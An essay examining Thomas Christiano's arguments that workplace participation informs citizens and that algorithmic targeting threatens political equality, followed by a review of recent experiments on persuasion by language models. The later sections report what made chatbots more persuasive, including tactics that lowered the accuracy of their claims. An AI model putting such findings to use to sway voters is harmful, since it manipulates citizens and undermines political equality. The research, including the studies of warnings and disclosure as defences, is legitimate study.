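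Christiano thinks many people don't reason this way. They judge their party or movement by its results, but judge their own conduct by whether they have done their fair share. People who recycle do the same, although no single bottle makes a difference. This plausibly explains why people vote, but it explains less about why they would inform themselves, because someone can think that her fair share includes voting but very little reading. Christiano accepts that whether people inform themselves for this reason depends on how informed they think they ought to be, and that nobody has a clear model of how the wish to do one's fair share works in politics.

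### A say at work

Downs thought the division of labour made political inequality unavoidable. Christiano replied that politics shapes the division of labour, so citizens can change it. In the 2017 review he had already suggested that unions once gave many working-class people free political information, and that their decline might help explain the rise of right-wing nationalism in the United States, Britain and France. In the 2019 article he argued more generally that having a say at work makes people better informed and so more powerful as citizens.

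He expects this to happen in three ways. Workers who help run a firm need to understand the laws and policies that affect it, and they pass on what they learn to colleagues and relatives. A large union can employ experts whose advice gives members a good shortcut. Members also get practice in arguing about decisions whose consequences they will live with. Carole Pateman argued in 1970 that taking part at work makes people feel more capable of influencing politics, and Christiano adds that it should leave them better informed. His proposal covers unions, worker ownership and systems such as Germany's, where the law gives employees of firms with more than 2,000 workers a part in management.

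Christiano supports the argument with studies of American unions. In the 2019 article, he cites Sung Eun Kim and Yotam Margalit (2017) for the finding that union members know more than non-members about issues that matter to both, and hold more nuanced views. *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy* compares union members with other people in the same jobs, and adds a 2019 study by David MacDonald. Christiano also cites Michael Becher and Daniel Stegmueller's 2020 study of the US Congress for the finding that politicians' usual bias towards the wealthy is absent in districts with many union members.

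The titles of all three studies present unions as a cause, but Christiano reports the findings without giving the size of the effects or explaining how the researchers ruled out other causes. Comparing people in the same jobs removes differences between occupations, but people who already follow politics may still be more likely to join a union. Districts with strong unions may also have other features, such as a long history of left-wing politics, that make their representatives attentive to poorer voters.

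Even if unions make representatives more responsive, they may not do it by informing their members. The 2019 article reports that the effect seems to come mainly through voting rather than campaign donations. That fits Christiano's account, but unions could also produce this effect just by endorsing a candidate and getting their members to the polls. The studies are about unions, so they provide little evidence about worker ownership or seats on company boards. Christiano concedes that he has no conclusive proof and that social scientists would have to test the idea.

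Christopher Wonnell's *Reply to "Democracy, Participation, and Information"* (2019) separates the article's defence of democracy from its plan for improving it. The distinction is useful because the defence could succeed even if having a say at work taught people nothing about politics. In *Two Fallacies of Democratic Design*, the political theorist Samuel Bagg rejects the general idea behind the plan, calling it a mistake to assume that making decisions within firms more democratic will improve democracy in society at large.

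Christiano himself raised another objection, that a democracy should be impartial between its citizens' values, but his plan seems to favour people who care about economic issues over those who care more about, say, religion. He replied that nearly everyone has a stake in how the law organises economic life, and that the plan leaves workers free to reach their own conclusions. He also doubted that the plan would make firms less efficient, because northern Europe has combined strong unions with successful economies.

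### The talks on algorithms

Christiano presented the workplace argument in San Diego in May 2019 and published it that December. The first talk on "Algorithms, Manipulation and Democracy" listed in his CV was at a Princeton conference on algorithms and democracy in November 2019. He gave a talk with the same title by Zoom in May 2020, at a Princeton conference on externalities, and again in December 2020, at a conference for papers intended for the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*.

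The paper appeared in volume 52, number 1 of the journal, dated January 2022. The issue opens with *The Political Philosophy of Data and AI*, by Annette Zimmermann, Kate Vredenburgh and Seth Lazar (Canadian Journal of Philosophy 2022). The CV does not name the organisers of the December conference, but Zimmermann and Vredenburgh may have helped to organise it, since Christiano thanks them for comments on earlier drafts.

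Christiano's earlier work probably led him to algorithms, though he doesn't explain in his article on them what drew him to the subject. In the 2019 article, he had already suggested that workers with better free information would be better at "sorting out the wheat from the chaff" online and less open to demagogues. In the article on algorithms, he says the strategy he had pursued most in his recent work was to strengthen the informational power of middle- and lower-class people.

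## The 2021 article on algorithms and manipulation

Christiano published "Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy" online on 15 November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. The article is about targeted political messages and recommender systems, such as software that suggests books to online shoppers. It does not discuss conversational AI.

Christiano's main concern about algorithms is their effect on political equality, which requires that citizens have equal shares of effective power over their society. He fears that people who can pay for algorithms to spread their message, and who know enough about politics to see through other people's messages, will gain power over citizens who can do neither. He also mentions that algorithms might harm democracy by polarising voters or spreading fake news.

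### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually define manipulation by the motives of one person dealing with another. Christiano wants a definition that also fits a campaign sending messages to millions of strangers. He begins by rejecting three existing definitions.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks influence is manipulative when it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's rational abilities. Christiano objects that people often reason badly without realising it. Someone who sincerely believes a poor argument and convinces a friend with it has not manipulated the friend. The philosopher Allen Wood says that manipulators undercut or subvert their targets' reason. But manipulators often exploit an existing weakness. A campaigner who relies on voters' habit of assuming guilt by association leaves them no worse at reasoning than before.

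The remaining definition, from work by Christian Coons and Michael Weber, is that manipulators don't care whether their targets reach a belief in a justified way. Christiano offers two counterexamples. A regretful manipulator would rather give good reasons, but she doesn't expect them to work and cares more about the result. Another person gives an excellent argument but would happily have used a bad one. She is a manipulative person, but it isn't clear that she has manipulated anybody.

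Klenk (2023) defends an "indifference view" of this kind and applies it to algorithms. A defender could say that the regretful manipulator is indifferent in the relevant sense, because her concern for good reasons did not affect her choice of method. The person with the excellent argument is a harder case for the view.

Christiano doubts that anyone will find necessary and sufficient conditions for wrongful manipulation, so he offers only a sufficient one. Suppose a campaign tells a pensioner that a candidate plans to cut his pension. The campaign wrongfully manipulates him if it changes his mind through flawed reasoning and knows that this works because he doesn't notice the flaw or can't correct it. The condition also requires their purposes to conflict, so that without the flaw he would have made a choice the campaign didn't want. The flaw might be a false premise, a hasty inference, or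 fear, anger or pride that interferes with his thinking.

Objective manipulation is the form that applies to mass communication. Someone starts a process that exploits flaws in people's reasoning, and either intends or welcomes the damage to their grasp of the reasons. The process is aimed impersonally at many people and may work on only a few, who must not be responsible for falling for it. This excludes voters who have every means of seeing through a demagogue but let themselves get carried away. Christiano thinks that such voters may do wrong and may damage public debate, but that they don't threaten political equality, which concerns whether people have the means to avoid manipulation.

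Both versions assume that somebody knows about the effect, or at least welcomes it. Suppose engineers program a platform to maximise the time people spend on it, and the software ends up sending frightening stories to anxious users. As Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* points out, algorithms don't seem to have intentions, and their creators need not have manipulative ones. Christiano traces manipulation by algorithms to the ends their programmers set, but these engineers chose only the end and may not know how the software achieves it. His definition doesn't clearly cover a company that never checks for the effect, though it does cover one that discovers the effect and is glad of it.

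Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, published in the same journal, put less weight than Christiano does on what one party does to another. They argue that the privacy, exploitation and manipulation objections to automated influence are all stronger in a structural form. Christiano partly agrees. He thinks manipulation threatens equality when it systematically divides people into manipulators and manipulated, but his account still requires a manipulator.

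### Buying books and choosing treatment

A nudge changes how people choose without changing their options or what the options cost. In the standard example, from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, an employer enrols workers in a pension plan unless they opt out, and many more of them end up with a pension. Christiano thinks this manipulates only the workers who accept the default out of inertia, and usually doesn't wrong even them, because they would choose a pension if they had time to think. Workers who want no pension opt out. So whether a message manipulates someone depends partly on who receives it.

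Hypernudging is nudging that an algorithm keeps adjusting as it gets new data about the person and others. Google Maps does this when it recalculates a route after a wrong turn. Microtargeting uses data to send particular messages to the narrow groups most likely to respond to them. A campaign can use it to remind supporters to vote, or to send half-truths to people who will find them frightening.

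Christiano writes that when he buys a book on Amazon, the site recommends others, but he has usually read them already or they are too far from his interests. Occasionally one is useful. He knows the literature, so at worst the recommendations waste his time.

He then imagines needing urgent treatment to stay alive while knowing very little about medicine. A system run by a company that wants to sell him the most expensive treatment might almost determine his choice, because he is ignorant, frightened and short of time. The danger comes from combining his vulnerability with the seller's conflicting interest. Vulnerability alone isn't enough for manipulation, since a conscientious doctor could advise the same patient without exploiting his fear, and someone could design a recommender system to do the same.

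Politics falls between these cases, since activists may share some of a voter's aims but not others. Christiano considers political persuasion legitimate when the persuader acknowledges that their aims may match or conflict with the voter's, and manipulative when they don't acknowledge the possible conflict.

Karen Yeung and others have argued that hypernudging is especially opaque, depends on surveillance and exploits weaknesses in people's thinking. Christiano doubts that any of these features is distinctive. He doesn't know how advertisers choose what he sees on television either, and door-to-door campaigners have long kept records of which supporters to remind on polling day. Algorithms needn't exploit weaknesses, because a platform could use them to show people opposing views. He thinks hypernudging differs in the scale of its data, the precision of its targeting and the speed of its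 updating.

He may have dismissed opacity too quickly. *Microtargeting, voters' unawareness, and democracy* (2025) uses a formal model to compare two effects of online news: interest groups can target voters, and voters may not know who produced a story. Both make voters worse off, but only ignorance of the source can change the outcome of an election. This result is theoretical and concerns one kind of opacity. A reader can know who sent a message without knowing why an algorithm chose her to receive it.

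Tiny effects add up when a message reaches many people. Christiano supposes that a recommendation has a 0.001 percent chance of producing a purchase and reaches 10 million people. He gives the result as ten thousand purchases, but it is 100. Ten thousand would require a chance of 0.1 percent, which is 0.001 as a decimal, so he probably confused the decimal with the percentage. Ten thousand votes could decide a close national election, but a hundred almost never would. How worrying the aggregate effect is therefore depends on how persuasive the messages are.

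### Employers and Employees

Christiano assumes a society that already gives everyone an equal vote, free expression and the right to run for office. If everyone were also fully informed, he thinks these rights would be enough for political equality. In practice, information takes time and money to get, so the remaining differences in power are mainly differences in informational power.

Part of this power is the ability to find and understand information. Citizens need it to work out what their interests are, what justice requires and which politicians will pursue these aims effectively. He compares a vote without this ability to a car whose owner can't drive and doesn't know where to go. The other part is the ability to spread information. Election campaigns, broadcasting and algorithms are expensive, so better-off people pay for most of them. He cites the usual view that American campaign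 money comes mainly from the top tenth of earners, and research finding that richer people tend to want less redistribution.

Christiano applies Downs's account of free information to a simple model with two groups. Employers, who include lawyers and other professionals, learn a good deal about law and politics from work and from one another. Employees follow orders, have no union and no say in the firm, and learn very little this way. In the United States they have probably also gone to worse schools, because they live in neighbourhoods that raise less property tax.

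The gap then tends to widen, because Employees have less experience discovering that their information was wrong. They are less likely to look for more, and they rely on whatever catches their attention on television or social media. Christiano stresses that they are no less intelligent and can tell when their interests suffer, but they lack a sense of how the political system connects with those interests. They can still follow a party that serves them, though politicians respond more to voters who know something about policy.

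Suppose some Employers oppose a tax on high incomes. They pay for an algorithm that finds Employees who are worried about their jobs and sends them a misleading claim that the tax will close their workplaces. Another Employer could ask a colleague whether this is true, but an Employee may not know anyone who could say. This meets the two basic conditions Christiano identifies: the people paying for the message have different interests from its recipients, and the recipients are less able to judge it. He concludes that the Employers have more power over the decision even though everyone has one vote.

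The model shows how manipulation could happen, but not how often it does. As Christiano acknowledges, the better off are a diverse group, so some of them will pay for messages that contradict the others'. He also assumes that people who handle conflicting information at work become less easily swayed by messages that merely confirm what they believe. Brennan's "hooligans" suggest that knowledge doesn't always have this effect.

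### Three remedies and a right

Christiano's first remedy is to make platforms show every user a range of opinions, much as the Fairness Doctrine required of American broadcasters until the late 1980s. As a weaker measure, platforms could warn users about dubious and manipulative content. He would also improve schools in poorer neighbourhoods and give workers a say in their firms, so that citizens can better judge messages for themselves. Finally, he wants more groups to be able to pay for political communication. He suggests stronger protection for union organising, and mentions a proposal to give citizens vouchers to spend only on associations that represent them.

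He thinks justice requires some of this. The interests that support a right to vote also support a right to what he calls the cognitive conditions of effective participation, because people gain little from a vote they can't connect with their aims.

Christiano argues that people aren't responsible for failing to seek information they don't know they lack. This is his answer to the objection that adults should be left to inform themselves about politics, just as they are often left to find their own jobs once society has educated them. Nobody blames children for failing to arrange their own education, and a worker in the Employees' position may likewise never realise what she is missing. He concludes that workers have a right to take part in running their workplaces, through either a democratic union or a democratic firm.

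This is a good argument for a right to the conditions of informed citizenship, but a weaker one for changing the workplace. Adult education or better public broadcasting might also provide those conditions, and retired and unemployed people would gain only indirectly from changes at work. The case for workplace changes also depends on the limited evidence from the union studies.

Christiano defended worker participation on other grounds in a 2022 article on fair markets. According to the abstract in the University of Arizona's list of his publications, he treats participation as a remedy for unequal power in markets, and the argument "does not entail a general requirement of worker participation". The two articles are compatible, but a universal right to participate would have to rest on the 2021 argument about political knowledge.

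### Do tailored messages work better?

Christiano called his argument "extremely speculative". He wrote that research on how algorithms affect political participation was at an early stage, and that most studies of hypernudging and microtargeting had been about commerce. He also cited Yochai Benkler, Robert Faris and Hal Roberts, who argued in 2018 that algorithms did not yet have an outsized influence on politics. They pointed out that polarisation was happening mostly on the right, among people who used little social media.

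Christiano seems not to have written about the subject again. His March 2024 CV and the University of Arizona's publication list, as of April 2026, show no later publication on algorithms or AI. Nobody appears to have published a reply to the article. The best test of its argument comes from experiments with language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can write a different message for every voter.

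Early findings differed. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested parts of a possible "manipulation machine" that would write political ads to match people's personalities, inferred from what they read. They found that the tailored ads worked better. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, reported that tailoring messages to people's demographics had made no difference in their own study, but expected that later research might find gains.

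So far, the larger studies have found small gains or none from tailoring messages to the recipient. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue with about 3,700 Americans, half about immigration and half about teachers' political views in the classroom. Its messages moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points on average. Tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic one, although the experiments could have detected a difference of two points.

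Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Giving the model personal information added an average of 0.43 points to its effect, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added more than two points.

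Other settings have produced more mixed results. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, cited in the research review in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), describes an experiment in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponents. However, outperforming a person is a different test from outperforming the same chatbot without that information. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), tailored appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones. A campaign with bad data might therefore do better with generic messages.

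These results count against the idea that precise tailoring makes messages much more persuasive. They are less relevant to the other use of microtargeting, choosing whom to contact. Researchers assign people to messages at random, whereas a campaign can look for the voters most likely to respond and ignore the rest.

The experiments also suggest that the article left out the more powerful technology, conversational AI. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and that more than a third of one model's effect remained a month later. Argyle and colleagues found no advantage for conversation, but their study was much smaller.

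Cost may matter less than Christiano supposed. In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. With its help, a small model that anyone can download was at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial system. Unions and poorer groups could use such tools too, but they would still have to get people to talk to the chatbot, which is easier for a campaign with money.

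### Are less informed people easier to persuade?

If Christiano is right, people who know less about politics should be easier to manipulate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some support. In its experiments, AI was more persuasive than every group of people tested, including elite debaters, whom it beat by 4.6 points. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and still 5.4 points among those who knew more. The difference fits Christiano's prediction, but it is modest, and it measures AI's advantage over human persuaders, not how far each group changed its mind.

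Changing someone's mind isn't necessarily manipulating them. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it lost its advantage over coached debaters, so it had apparently won by supplying more information. If the information is true and relevant, this isn't manipulation by Christiano's definition.

It often isn't true, though. In the 2025 experiments, telling one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts reduced its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent. But falsehood doesn't seem to persuade people, since Hackenburg and colleagues also told a model to make things up and found no significant gain in persuasion. We therefore can't judge how much manipulation took place from the size of a change in opinion.

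His view that people depend on others to correct them has better support. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss questions about physics, probability and logic with a chatbot. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed a reliable chatbot 67 percent of the time and an unreliable one 21 percent of the time. Without this feedback, a chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38 percent of the time.

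Voters seldom get feedback this quickly, and many never find out whether a claim about a tax was correct. A well-informed colleague or a union's economist could partly make up for that. Jones and colleagues also found that people who scored high on a measure of enjoying hard thinking resisted persuasion best. That trait is different from political knowledge picked up at work, though arguing about how a firm is run might encourage both.

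### Do warnings help?

The evidence for warnings is more encouraging than one would expect from the article, which treats them as a lesser alternative to diverse content. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies, with 3,208 participants, in which a short general warning that AI might try to persuade participants made them less susceptible in political conversations.

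More specific disclosure can have a large effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants first saw a screen revealing the chatbot's aim and exact instructions. This reduced persuasion by about six points on some issues and nearly eight on those where people were easier to persuade. Another disclosure screen had no significant effect, so the details of a warning matter. The first screen's effect also fits Christiano's view that political persuaders should acknowledge a possible conflict of aims, since people resisted more once they knew the chatbot's aim.

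A campaign that wants to manipulate voters won't volunteer this information, so a government or platform would have to require it. A voter who has learned to distrust a message about a tax still has to work out whether the tax would be good for her. Christiano expects better schools and a say at work to help her do that.
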